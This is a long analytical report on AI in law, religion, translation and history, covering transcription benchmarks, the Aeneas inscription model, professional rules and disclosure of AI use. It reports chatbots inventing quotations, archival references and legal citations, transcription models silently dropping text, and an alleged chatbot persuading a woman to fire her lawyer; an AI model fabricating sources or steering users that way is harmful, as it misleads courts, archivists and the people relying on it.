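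How well AI reads handwriting depends on the documents tested. After Google released Gemini 3, some users said its error rates were "comparable to the very best humans". Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026) dispute such claims in *METATR*. They tested 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages, 63% of them handwritten. On ten pages of modern Chinese handwriting, Gemini 3 Pro had a character error rate of 5.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 13.8% and GPT-5.1 41.8%. One small model had a rate of 904.3%, since rates can exceed 100% when a model adds characters that aren't in the source. For historical documents, Boillet and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark of print and handwriting on which the best commercial model was 80.9% accurate.

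Boillet and colleagues work for Teklia, a company that sells text recognition, so they have some interest in the problem remaining unsolved. All three of those developers have since released newer models, so current error rates are probably lower. But on *WildHandBench*, an August 2026 benchmark of handwritten text, tables and formulas, the best of 18 models still scored only 71.85%. The benchmark isn't specific to historical documents, and its score combines different tasks, so one can't convert it into a character error rate.

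Print is easier to transcribe, and AI already rivals people at it. In the study that supplied the keystroke definition, Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribed German patents from 1877 to 1918 more accurately than the research assistants did in 27 of 41 files. Many of its mistakes involved the long s, an old form of the letter that looks like an f. Models trained on a particular collection can be more accurate than general ones. *A Benchmark of State-Space Models vs. Transformers and BiLSTM-based Models* (2026) reports character error rates of 7.23% to 10.50% for Gemini on old newspapers, compared with 1.83% to 2.66% on roman type for models trained on the same library's collection.

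Using one program to correct another's transcription can reduce errors or add them. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) lowered the character error rate for historical newspapers to 1.53% and the word error rate to 4.93% this way, which still leaves about 15 wrong words in a 300-word article. A smaller model raised the character error rate of one program's output from 3.66% to 4.80% because it tended to add text instead of correcting the existing text.

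A low average can hide serious errors of this kind. *When Low CER is Not Enough*, a 2026 study of typewritten papers from the Uruguayan dictatorship, looks for invented text in transcriptions with low character error rates (CER). Its prompt told models not to invent anything and to mark unreadable passages as illegible. In Havana, Sanjurjo found omissions more typical than inventions. His model transcribed the clerks' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately, but it left things out without marking the gaps, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. If a model skips "died of fever 3 June" on a page of 2,000 characters, the character error rate rises by only one percentage point. Omissions are also harder to catch than invented details because they leave nothing in the transcription for a checker to look up.

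Sanjurjo's team therefore designed its workflow assuming that the model will make mistakes. Each page gets two blind readings, and the database records a confidence level for each field instead of one for the whole entry. It keeps what was read on the page separate from what was inferred, and stores every correction instead of overwriting the old value. People make any decision that changes the meaning of a record. Double reading should catch many random slips, but if the same model did both readings, it could easily miss the same faint note twice. With one researcher in Havana and three in Glasgow, the team could not realistically have read all twelve volumes, which run to tens of thousands of pages, by eye.

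### Aeneas and the historians

The best-known test of historians working with AI involves Latin inscriptions. Many are broken or worn, and specialists fill in the missing text and work out when and where each inscription was made, largely by comparing it with similar texts, known as parallels. *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes Aeneas, a model that Google DeepMind and several universities built to do the same work.

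On its own, the AI model Aeneas assigned inscriptions to the right one of 62 Roman provinces 72% of the time, and its dates were on average 13 years from the range historians had given. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct restoration was among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. The researchers also asked 23 historians to do these tasks with and without the model. Historians using Aeneas were better at restoring text and identifying the province than historians or the model alone. They found the parallel inscriptions it suggested a useful starting point in 90% of cases, and their confidence rose by 44%.

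Accuracy rose along with confidence. A rise in confidence alone would be worrying, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions. A greater limitation is that the "correct" date of an inscription is often just the date earlier scholars agreed on, so a model trained on their work may score well by repeating their mistakes. The test also came from the model's developers and involved only 23 people.

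Aeneas has two features that make its output easier to judge than a chatbot's. A historian can look up the parallels it offers and decide whether they really resemble the text being studied. The model also gives a spread of possible dates instead of a single year. For the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, it produced two peaks, one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20. These roughly match the two sides of a long-running scholarly debate, which the larger peak alone would not have revealed.

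### Documents that never existed

Chatbots also invent sources. Ruchniewicz asked one for quotations from Hitler's speeches before 1939 and received several plausible ones, with dates. When he asked where they came from, it named a nonexistent book, a collection supposedly published in Warsaw in 1989. A historian of modern Germany was likely to check, but a student in a hurry might not have.

Archivists now receive requests for documents that AI tools have invented. In 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives cover more than a century of wars, warned that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot were producing false references to its records. It advised researchers to use its online catalogue or the references in published scholarship. It added that if a document could not be found, that did not mean the committee was hiding it.

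In December 2025, Scientific American reported the Library of Virginia's estimate that ChatGPT had written about 15% of its emailed reference questions. Some of these questions cited books or unique documents that did not exist. The estimate rests on staff impressions, and a researcher may use ChatGPT to write an email about a real document.

A fabricated archival reference takes much more work to disprove than a fabricated court case, because archives often catalogue their holdings only by the box or folder. If a chatbot cites a letter of 4 June 1764 in box 12, and box 12 holds 200 unlisted letters, an archivist has to go through them all. Failing to find the letter still doesn't prove that the chatbot invented it, because somebody may have put it back in the wrong box.

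The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to check their references first and to say when one came from AI. It also expected to limit the time its staff spend verifying references. That is a sensible way to protect a small staff, but it may mean less help for a researcher looking for a real letter that nobody has catalogued.

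## Why do some professions have enforceable rules and others only advice?

Florida's Supreme Court adopted its statewide AI rule almost exactly three years after Judge Starr's standing order. In the same period, the American Historical Association approved principles that carry no penalties, and most American churches, according to their pastors, wrote no AI policy. Five differences between the professions might explain these outcomes: who can detect an error, whom it harms, who can punish it, how centralised authority is, and how much commercial pressure there is to use AI.

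| | Lawyers | Clergy | Translators | Historians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can detect an error? | The opponent and the judge, using the same databases | Listeners may notice a misquoted verse, but not how the preacher prepared | Someone who reads both languages, which often excludes the client | A specialist who goes back to the document, perhaps years later |
| Whom does it harm? | The client, the opponent and the court | The congregation or the person asking | The client and the readers | Other historians and their readers |
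| Who can punish it? | The judge, in the same case, and the licensing body | A bishop, a denomination or the congregation that employs the preacher | The client, by withholding work; associations can punish only members | Journals, publishers and universities |
| How centralised is authority? | Highly, within each state or country | From very highly to hardly at all | Weakly; most standards are voluntary | Weakly |
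| How strong is market pressure? | Fairly strong, since research takes paid hours | Weak; the main pressure is lack of time | Very strong, since clients set prices and workflows | Weak |

### Why the courts moved quickly

The difference seems to depend mostly on whether someone is likely to catch and punish errors. A lawyer's brief goes to an opponent whose job is to find fault with it and a judge who can impose a penalty in the same case. Courts have also started making the offending side compensate its opponent. In Illinois, Ochsner reports, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered fake citations in their filing. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026) describes a case in which the court awarded the other side more than $55,000 in fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. By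 contrast, few readers gain anything from checking a historian's footnotes, and nobody reimburses archivists for time spent looking for letters that a chatbot invented.

Non-existent precedents also harm courts. Judges who search for them lose time they could spend on other cases, so the people who write the rules have their own reason to want such rules.

The growing number of cases helps to explain the timing. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a software vendor's tally from Charlotin's database, counts 14 American decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to early October. A judge could handle a few such cases with Rule 11 and a personal standing order, but as cases increased, judges issued more of these orders. A state supreme court can replace all of its judges' orders at once, and Florida's supreme court only had to add an item to a rule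 on signatures that lawyers already knew.

Central authority made the rules uniform, but rules could be enforceable without it. Judge Starr acted alone, and his order still bound every lawyer who appeared before him. Courts also don't always use their power to make rules. The Fifth Circuit, for example, dropped its proposed certificate. Market pressure probably has more effect on how many errors people make than on whether those errors are punished, since translators face the most pressure and very few penalties.

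Four professions are too few to separate the effects of five causes or rank them. Comparing different work by the same people is more informative. A lawyer writing a court brief and a private memo to a client has the same licence and the same pressure on fees, but no opponent reads the memo. If detection matters as much as it seems to, the rules should be stricter for the brief, and they are. Florida's rule covers only court documents, and the American Bar Association's committee accepted lighter review for some work outside court.

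### Four hard cases

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is at least as centralised as any state's courts. Its leaders reached 32,000 congregations with one handbook update. Deseret News, which the church owns, reports that several leaders of other faiths at a summit in Athens in May 2026 were surprised to learn that such a handbook existed. Yet the church's four principles on AI name no penalty. One plausible reason is that congregants cannot observe how a speaker prepared a talk, so the rule on preparation would be hard for any authority to enforce. Another is that the speakers are unpaid volunteers, and a church that punished them might soon struggle to find speakers.

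Evangelical and Jewish communities, by contrast, have no central authority. At the same summit, Jeanette Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition hoped to learn from the Latter-day Saints but saw obstacles to copying them. Doran Katz of Tikvah, a Jewish educational institution, said that "no centralization like that can be expected in Israel or Judaism." A community can still produce advice without a central authority, as Southern Baptists and Reform rabbis have done. It can also impose penalties. An independent congregation that hires its own pastor can dismiss him, which is a harsher penalty than most lawyers receive for a fake citation. A few strict churches could therefore have enforceable rules, as a few strict judges did in 2023, but no higher body could turn these into a single rule for everyone.

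Translators' associations can discipline their members but have little control over clients. The American Translators Association's *ATA Code of Ethics and Professional Responsibility* (2023) applies only to members, and a client who dislikes a member's terms can hire someone else. Competition law stops the association from gaining more control. Its *Antitrust Compliance Policy* bars members from agreeing on fees or jointly refusing to work for a company whose practices they oppose. The association may name companies that have broken its code but may not call for a boycott. It can advise translators to take great care when post-editing a contract, but it can't organise them to refuse the job at half the usual rate.

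Quebec's experience suggests that legal backing alone would not solve this. The province's order of translators, terminologists and interpreters, OTTIAQ, has a code of ethics with the status of an official regulation (Québec Official Publisher's *Code of Ethics*). It also has a disciplinary council and a procedure against offenders who aren't members (OTTIAQ's *Rapport annuel 2024-2025*, 2025). Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed its members in late 2025 and found that clients often insisted on AI tools. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% said they were thinking of it. Fewer than a fifth of members started the survey, though, and unhappy members may have been more likely to answer. Quebec law restricts the title of certified translator but lets anyone do the work. A translator who loses the title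 can therefore keep translating, while a disbarred lawyer can't file a brief for a client. Whether people need the profession's permission to work seems to matter as much as any of the five differences in the table.

Historians tried enforcement and gave it up. The American Historical Association began hearing complaints of misconduct in the late 1980s, shortly after it adopted a written standard, and stopped in May 2003. Its council explained that the association had "virtually no sanctions". The process ended in a letter that was usually confidential, and many obvious cases of plagiarism went unexamined because nobody would file a formal complaint. The need to stay neutral also kept the association from commenting on scandals in the news. History News Network's *History journals* reports the association's view that journals, publishers and universities were better placed to act because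 they had real sanctions, though journal editors preferred to handle plagiarism case by case. This episode is better evidence than the AI principles are, because historians had a central body and a written standard and still could not enforce it.

### Abbott on competition for work

The American sociologist Andrew Abbott would probably have started with Quebec's distinction between a title and the work behind it. In *The System of Professions* (1988), he argued that professions compete for control over kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. A profession with full jurisdiction sets the standards for a task, performs it and judges the results. A profession may also have weaker control, such as supervising work that others do. Earlier sociologists had mostly followed one profession at a time as it acquired schools, an association and a code of ethics, and Abbott thought they had overlooked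 its rivals. When one group neglects or loses a jurisdiction, another takes it over. He devoted a chapter to how the American clergy gave up the work of handling people's personal problems to psychiatry.

A licence is not enough to win such contests over work. *The professions as an object of study* (Understanding Society, 2008) quotes Abbott's point that beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write ethics codes. He argued that only abstract knowledge lets a group redefine its problems and take over new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism. On this account, AI is an unusual rival because it offers some of the abstract knowledge itself. It also has no association or licence, so the person taking over a lawyer's work may be the client using it.

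Abbott's theory predicts that a profession losing one task will claim another nearby. A translator quoted in CIOL's *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by a British institute for linguists, said that "ours becomes a risk management job." If machines write the drafts, translators can still claim the work of finding the dangerous mistakes, but this may give them less control than it appears to. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), which applies the theory to journalism, asks whether keeping authority in principle gives people control in practice. A post-editor, who corrects machine drafts, has little control over the translation without enough time to compare the draft with the original, even if they keep formal authority over it.

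Abbott also described an older argument among sociologists about the purpose of ethics codes. One group held that clients can't judge an expert's work, so codes and licences give them grounds for trust. On this view, norms on AI protect the public. A client can't tell a real precedent from a fabricated one, so the duty to verify requires somebody else to check. The other group thought professions were monopolies. Jeffrey Berlant, who studied medicine, argued that even ethics codes served to exclude outsiders. On this view, warnings about AI errors are partly a way to keep clients paying professionals.

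Professions' own statements of purpose can't settle the matter, because they can claim more than one aim at once. The translators' code, for example, aims to "protect the public, promote our professions." In an earlier comparison of ethics codes, Abbott added a third explanation, that codes also concern status within and outside a profession. He also found that enforcement depends on how visible the offence is, which fits the contrast between a lawyer's brief filed in court and a historian's private notes.

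### Telling the two readings apart

A rule that protects the public should be based on evidence of harm, bind the profession's own members even when that costs them money, and change if the technology improves. A rule that protects the profession from competition keeps outsiders away however well they do the work. American competition law draws a similar distinction. The FTC, the US competition regulator, ordered an association of conference interpreters to drop its rules on fees and travel payments, and did so without weighing any possible benefits. It dismissed charges against the association's rules on working hours and team size because there was little evidence that these harmed competition. The dismissal doesn't show that those rules helped anyone, but the distinction is a reasonable place to start, because a limit on an interpreter's hours could plausibly prevent mistakes, while a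 minimum fee does so much less directly.

Florida's rule that cited authorities must exist does well on this test. Hundreds of decisions document the harm. The rule adds to lawyers' work and reserves nothing for the profession, since people representing themselves may also use a chatbot as long as they check the citations. The burden falls unevenly, though. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, examined 114 cases of lawyers misusing AI and found that solo practices made up half of the 129 firms involved, and firms of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. Large firms may write the AI policies and escape the penalties, but they can also afford staff to check citations, so the imbalance isn't much evidence of self-protection.

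There is less evidence that lawyers' older rules against unauthorised practice protect the public. In most states, these rules make it an offence to give legal advice without a licence, and Engstrom and Knowlton (2026), in *Unauthorized Practice*, note that they also apply to technology providers. Rhode and Ricca (2014), in *Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, surveyed the officials who enforce them. In 42% of the jurisdictions that answered, lawyers made at least half of the complaints, and 69% of officials could not recall a serious injury to anyone in the past year. Those who could mostly cited immigration fraud, whose victims had paid large sums for nothing. The complaints figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who defend the rules as public protection assume that clients can't recognise bad advice, and if they can't, they won't complain about it.

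Comparing the quality of the work is a better test. Engstrom and Knowlton reviewed nearly a century of research and concluded that specially trained people without law degrees can give high-quality legal help. Texas had shelved a plan to license such helpers after critics insisted that only lawyers were competent. Even inexperienced lawyers charge about $300 an hour, so many people who can't get a cheaper helper go without help. Bednarz and Byram (2025) argue in *Regulating AI in the Delivery of Consumer-Facing Legal Services* that existing rules also discourage useful AI products. But evidence about trained people doesn't show that a chatbot is competent, and a similar review of AI advice could justify keeping some restrictions. Complaints also come from parties other than lawyers who have lost clients and people who took the advice. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples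 With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, an insurer sued OpenAI for unauthorised practice in March 2026, alleging that its tool had persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a settled disability claim.

By the same test, Al-Sharif's rule that only a qualified mufti may issue a fatwa looks like a defence of professional territory, because muftis give up nothing under it and it would apply however accurate AI became. But the Latter-day Saints reserve the preparation of talks to ordinary members, who have no fees or professional standing to protect, so a religious community can want such a rule for other reasons. The test rests on the assumption that a rule exists to prevent bad results, so it works poorly where people believe that a task counts only if the right person does it, as they do with voting. Few voters would accept a ballot that a program had filled in for them, however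 well it predicted their choice.

Quebec's translators are a less clear case. OTTIAQ (2024) warns the public against careless use of free translation tools and strongly advises hiring a certified professional, which also promotes its members' services. But it accepts that public tools can be useful for simple, general texts that aren't confidential. Members may well lose work because of this concession, since "generalist" was the most common specialism among the translators whom Bowker and Rodrigues surveyed. CIOL made a similar admission at its own conference, saying that the profession's long-standing message that AI is weak in non-European languages is probably out of date for a growing number of them. Both examples favour the public-protection reading. Stronger evidence would come from a study like Engstrom and Knowlton's that compared certified translators with uncertified ones and with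 amateurs using AI, on texts where mistakes matter.

Historians' rule against citing an AI-generated reference without checking the original is hard to see as self-serving. It adds to the writer's work and excludes nobody, since anyone may write history. The American Historical Association's principle that expertise must come before reliance on AI is easier to suspect of self-interest, because history departments need students and the principle gives students a reason to enrol. That suspicion would weaken if studies found that students who learned the subject first caught more of a chatbot's mistakes.

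## Should professionals disclose that they used AI, and do they?

Courts and religious bodies give different reasons for asking for disclosure. Canada's Federal Court wants it mainly so that the other side will check a document more closely. A committee of American Reform rabbis requires it so that a congregation doesn't credit its rabbi with words that AI wrote. England's Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil court procedure, wants disclosure for evidence but not for lawyers' arguments.

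### Canada, England and the Reform rabbis

The Federal Court issued its first notice on AI in December 2023 and revised it on 7 May 2024. The revised notice, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024), requires anyone who files a document prepared for litigation to declare in its first paragraph if AI generated any of the content. The sample declaration identifies the paragraphs that contain AI-generated content. A declaration is needed only if AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", so a lawyer who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft and then makes the changes by hand need not declare anything. The court promised that a declaration would not in itself count against anyone. The rule covers people without lawyers because they don't owe a lawyer's professional duties, and it also covers lawyers because the court thought it unfair to place special duties about AI only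 on people without them.

*Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports on a video in which Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, explained how to decide whether AI use must be declared. He told people to ask whether AI was doing something they would once have done themselves or given to a junior. On his reading, a lawyer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even after confirming that every case is real. This seems to require more disclosure than the notice, which exempts AI that only offers recommendations. Diner's question, taken literally, would also cover correcting grammar, though he said that people don't need to declare grammar checkers.

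*Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report published by the Civil Justice Council in February 2026, proposed much less disclosure for lawyers. A written argument would need no declaration if it bore the name of the lawyer taking professional responsibility for it. The council's working group worried that AI was becoming so integrated into legal software that it might soon be hard to tell when a lawyer had used it. Declarations could also raise more questions for judges and cause delays, and naming the tool might suggest that responsibility had passed from the lawyer to the software. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 likewise relies mostly on lawyers' existing duties.

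The working group took a stricter view of witness statements for trial, which are supposed to give a person's evidence in that person's own words. It proposed a declaration that AI had not generated the content, including by "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. If a witness says that a lorry was going "fairly fast", a chatbot asked to tidy the sentence might rephrase this as "at excessive speed". The new wording helps one side, and the judge has no way of knowing that the witness never said it.

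The final report, published in October 2026, kept the distinction between argument and evidence. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026), witnesses would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Expert witnesses could use AI for substantive work but would have to give enough detail for opponents and the court to test the evidence. The Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* adds that the working group decided not to require lawyers to make a general declaration or name their tools. Carolino's *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (2026) reports that the group also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI.

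Most respondents to the Civil Justice Council's consultation saw no need for new rules on lawyers' drafting, according to Weightmans' *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*. Weightmans is a law firm that itself responded, and lawyers have an interest in avoiding extra paperwork. The Council's recommendations are not yet rules, because the committee that writes the civil procedure rules still has to act on them. A judge has already told expert witnesses to be transparent about their use of AI (So, 2026, *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use*).

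| What AI did | Canada's Federal Court | England, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a lawyer's grammar | No declaration | No declaration |
| Found the leading cases, which the lawyer then verified | Declaration | No declaration |
| Drafted part of a legal argument | Declaration | No declaration, but a named lawyer answers for it |
| Wrote part of a witness's evidence for trial | Declaration | In effect forbidden, since the witness must declare that AI did not do this |
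| Wrote part of an expert's report | Disclosure under a separate code for experts | Declaration with enough detail to test the evidence |

Feivel Strauss, a rabbi in Palm Beach, asked the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), which represents Reform rabbis, whether he could take credit for poems he had used AI to create for his prayer group. He had chosen the themes and written the prompts, and he doubted that anyone without a sophisticated understanding of Judaism could have produced the results. The CCAR publishes its reply as responsum 5784.2, a written answer to a question of Jewish law.

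CCAR's *Artificial Intelligence and Authorship* compares Strauss to a homeowner who says "I built this house," which could mean that he did the carpentry himself or that he told a contractor what to build. The committee decided that for most people, Strauss included, AI is more like the contractor than a hammer, because it produces something they did not make with their own skill and effort. But a congregation that hears a rabbi call himself the author of a poem will assume he wrote it himself. Leaving out the AI is therefore *g'neivat daat*, deception, which Jewish law strictly forbids. Strauss could take credit for his own contribution but could not hide the program's. The committee suggested wording such as "I created this poem using AI".

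This argument depends on what listeners assume, which makes the house an awkward example. When a couple say they built their house in 2010, few people imagine them laying bricks, because people know that contractors usually do the building. Similarly, if congregations came to expect rabbis to use AI, a rabbi who didn't mention it would no longer deceive them. The committee seems to have recognized this, since it limited its answer to "the current moment". CCAR also cautions that its published responsa may not reflect its current policy.

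### When the words have to be the person's own

The English proposals and the responsum are consistent if disclosure matters most where an audience relies on the words being the person's own. Judges don't assume that the lawyer who signed a brief wrote every sentence, since juniors have long drafted briefs, but they need a witness statement to be the witness's own account so they can judge whether the witness is telling the truth. The Latter-day Saints' principles for church staff come close to this idea by calling for a label where AI content could mislead people about its authorship.

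The principle also gives sensible answers for translation. An importer reading a translated contract wants it to be accurate and has little reason to care who chose the words, while someone who buys a novel because of its translator does care. For historians, the principle probably needs widening. Readers of a history book rely on the author to have read the letters cited in the footnotes, so a historian who cites a letter after seeing only an AI summary of it misleads them, even if she writes the whole book herself.

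The principle applies less clearly to witness statements than the working group's proposals suggest. English solicitors usually prepare these statements, and a practice direction for business cases lets a lawyer take "primary responsibility for drafting". Many of the words therefore already come from someone other than the witness. But the lawyer must keep to the record of what the witness said and should avoid leading questions. A chatbot that fills gaps with likely words is poorly suited to this work, so it is reasonable to be stricter about AI than about solicitors.

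Canada's rule does not fit the principle, because it requires declarations on legal arguments that nobody expects the signer to have written alone. The rule therefore has to be justified by its effect on checking.

The European Union's AI Act takes an approach closer to England's. Under Article 50, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated it. The duty does not apply if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of a new housing law therefore doesn't have to label it if an editor has reviewed it and the paper takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, so a publisher might try to rely on a quick skim.

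Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act would have given developers of existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to their output, but would not have delayed publishers' duty to disclose AI use. That duty covers few of the documents in this report. Briefs, supply contracts and ordinary Sunday sermons aren't published to inform the public, but a museum's web page on the history of a current border dispute might be.

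### How many people declare

Almost nobody has complied with the Canadian rule. National Magazine's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know* reports an interview in which Chief Justice Paul Crampton said that "only three or four" of the almost 28,000 filings the Federal Court received in 2024 declared AI use. That is at most about one in 7,000. The 28,000 figure probably counts new cases, since immigration alone accounted for more than 24,000. A case usually involves several documents, so the rate per document would be even lower.

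Crampton saw three possible explanations: people weren't using AI to draft their submissions, didn't know about the notice, or were deliberately ignoring it. He later gave a reason to doubt the first. In an interview with Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, he said that more than half the room raise their hands when speakers at legal conferences ask who uses AI. Some of them may use it only in ways that need no declaration. But if only 1% of the 2024 filings had contained AI-written text, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

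The court discovered an undeclared use of AI in *Hussein*, a 2025 immigration case. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Verify and Disclose AI Use* (2025), the court could not find some of the cases a lawyer had cited and had to ask for copies several times. He eventually admitted relying on Visto.ai, a research tool made for Canadian immigration lawyers, without checking its citations. Associate Judge Catherine Moore called generative AI "a perfectly valid tool" but found that he had concealed his use of it. He had to pay $100 personally. Crampton described this as a signal and warned that the court could impose larger costs or start contempt proceedings.

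The court noticed the lawyer's use of AI only because two of the cases didn't exist, so the declaration rule played no part in exposing it. A lawyer who uses AI, checks everything and declares nothing is very unlikely to be found out. The threat of costs or contempt therefore falls mostly on people who also failed to check their work, and judges could already penalise them for that.

Other Canadian courts have mostly avoided disclosure rules. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use*, found that 82 of the 249 had rules or guidance on AI for the people appearing before them, and only 19 required disclosure. He recommends that courts requiring disclosure promise not to hold it against anyone, so that people who disclose are no worse off than those who don't. The promise is fair, but it can't be enough to get people to disclose, because the Federal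 Court had made it by May 2024 and still received almost no declarations that year.

Academic authors disclose AI use about as rarely. *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and more than 5.2 million papers. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, and most of the policies required disclosure. Estimated AI use rose sharply in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of a smaller set of papers. Of the about 75,000 in that set published since 2023, only 76 (0.1%) disclosed AI use.

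For comparison, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) estimated from unusual changes in word frequency that AI had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts in 2024. The two studies cover different papers, but that can't by itself explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

Not all of the authors who didn't disclose AI use broke a rule. Many journals exempt using AI to polish English, as the three history journals discussed earlier do, and word frequencies don't distinguish a polished paper from one that AI drafted. Some authors may also have disclosed their use on a submission form that readers never see. Disclosure rules aren't meant to reduce use, so He and Bu's other finding, that use grew equally at both kinds of journal, is a weaker criticism of the policies than it sounds.

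### What honesty costs

People who disclose AI use tend to lose trust. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in professors, analysts, designers, investment funds and others who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. Students' trust in a professor who had used AI for grading fell by 16%, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. The effect persisted across different wordings of the disclosure and when disclosure was compulsory. This is a problem for the Canadian assurance that judges will draw no adverse inference from disclosure, because opponents and clients have made no such promise, and even a judge may unintentionally trust the lawyer a little less.

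Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when somebody else exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. This favours disclosure only if exposure is likely. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in a lawyer by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. Staying silent then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. For a lawyer who has checked the citations, that chance is close to zero. However, the experiments mostly measured first impressions of strangers, and a judge who has known a lawyer for twenty years may react differently.

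Disclosing AI use seems to make sermons less credible too. In one part of *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues had 274 American Christians read a sermon. Some believed that a human preacher had written it, and others that an AI program had. The second group found it less credible, apparently because they doubted that a program could think or feel as a person does. The effect might be weaker with the rabbis' suggested wording, which also mentions the rabbi. The result contrasts with the approval of AI-written sermons in Barna's survey of practising Christians, which suggests that people may like the idea of such sermons more than the sermons themselves.

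In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues asked people to compare human and AI versions of rephrased passages, summaries and persuasive writing. The raters could not reliably tell which unlabeled version was human, but they strongly preferred whichever version was labeled as human, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. Rephrasing is the closest of these tasks to translation. If readers of translated novels behave similarly, the labels that CEATL wants on AI-translated books would put off some buyers regardless of the text's quality. CEATL might not mind, but a translator who had spent weeks correcting a machine draft would have reason to object.

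A rabbi shouldn't hide that he used AI for a poem, since his congregation may be entitled to think less of the poem for that reason. But when a lawyer's argument is sound and the citations are real, disclosing AI use makes readers trust the work less without giving them any better reason to.

### Does a declaration help anyone check the work?

Crampton and Diner both hoped that declarations would make opposing lawyers check more carefully. This could help a little, since a lawyer with two hours to check a brief containing 60 citations might sensibly start with the paragraphs that AI wrote.

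People who read the court's notice and declare their AI use probably also check their citations. Nearly all the filings that AI helped to write, including the careless ones, carry no declaration. An opponent who checks a filing less carefully because it has no declaration will therefore scrutinize the safer documents and trust the riskier ones, which is worse than having no rule.

The technology lawyer Barry Sookman objected to the Canadian rule on different grounds when the court announced it. In *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, he saw no cogent reason for a declaration once a person has properly verified the content. He is right about citations that don't exist, because a verified case is real whoever found it. His argument is weaker when AI presents a disputed reading as settled, because a lawyer who wanted that answer can easily miss the dispute.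 But a note that AI wrote paragraphs 20 to 30 doesn't identify the missing decisions for the other side, which already has good reason to look for them.

Some courts have asked lawyers to make their citations easier to check. Ontario requires every factum (a written argument) to include a certificate that its authorities are authentic, whether or not anyone used AI. Quebec's Court of Appeal encourages lawyers to link their citations to credible sources (Mach 2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*), and British Columbia's Provincial Court asks for links with page and paragraph numbers. A link to the right paragraph lets a clerk see within seconds whether the case exists and contains the quoted words. This catches a lawyer's own mistakes as well as it catches AI's, and it doesn't require the lawyer to disclose AI use.

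Disclosure is more useful when it lets a reader repeat or test a step. The expert's declaration in the English proposals is meant to do this. If an engineer declares that AI picked 40 relevant inspection reports out of 9,000, the other side can ask how it chose them and look for any it missed. The interim report also includes a question about whether parties should be able to file a witness statement translated by a publicly available machine translation tool if they name the tool, since opponents would have the original and could run it through the tool themselves. That would show whether anyone had altered the output, but it wouldn't reveal a mistranslation, because the same tool would probably repeat it.

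A declaration that AI helped with a document will become less informative as more people use AI. If 95 of every 100 briefs carried one, an opponent would learn almost nothing from it and would still have to check every brief. Ontario's certificate avoids this problem because it covers the authorities a lawyer cites, regardless of how the lawyer found them.

A witness's declaration that AI did *not* shape the evidence would become more informative, since it would single out a rarer kind of document. It would also become harder to make honestly, because email programs and word processors already suggest phrases unprompted, and a witness may not remember which ones they accepted. The final English wording makes this easier, since a witness only has to know whether software influenced the substance, not whether it corrected a spelling. The court would still largely have to rely on the witness's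 word, although a lawyer could ask about it in cross-examination.

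## How is AI-assisted interpretation checked, and how often does checking fail?

Someone still has to compare a brief with the cases it cites, whatever the lawyer declares about AI. Law firms and courts did this long before chatbots, and the same checks can be used on a historian's footnote or a mufti's quotation from a commentary. Most measurements of how often these checks catch errors come from law, where researchers can insert a wrong page number into a real brief and count how often a checker notices.

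### Four checks on one citation

The checker confirms that the source exists, compares the quotation with the original, decides whether the source supports the claim, and then looks for opposing authority. This order saves time because the checker doesn't study the reasoning of a case before finding out that it doesn't exist.

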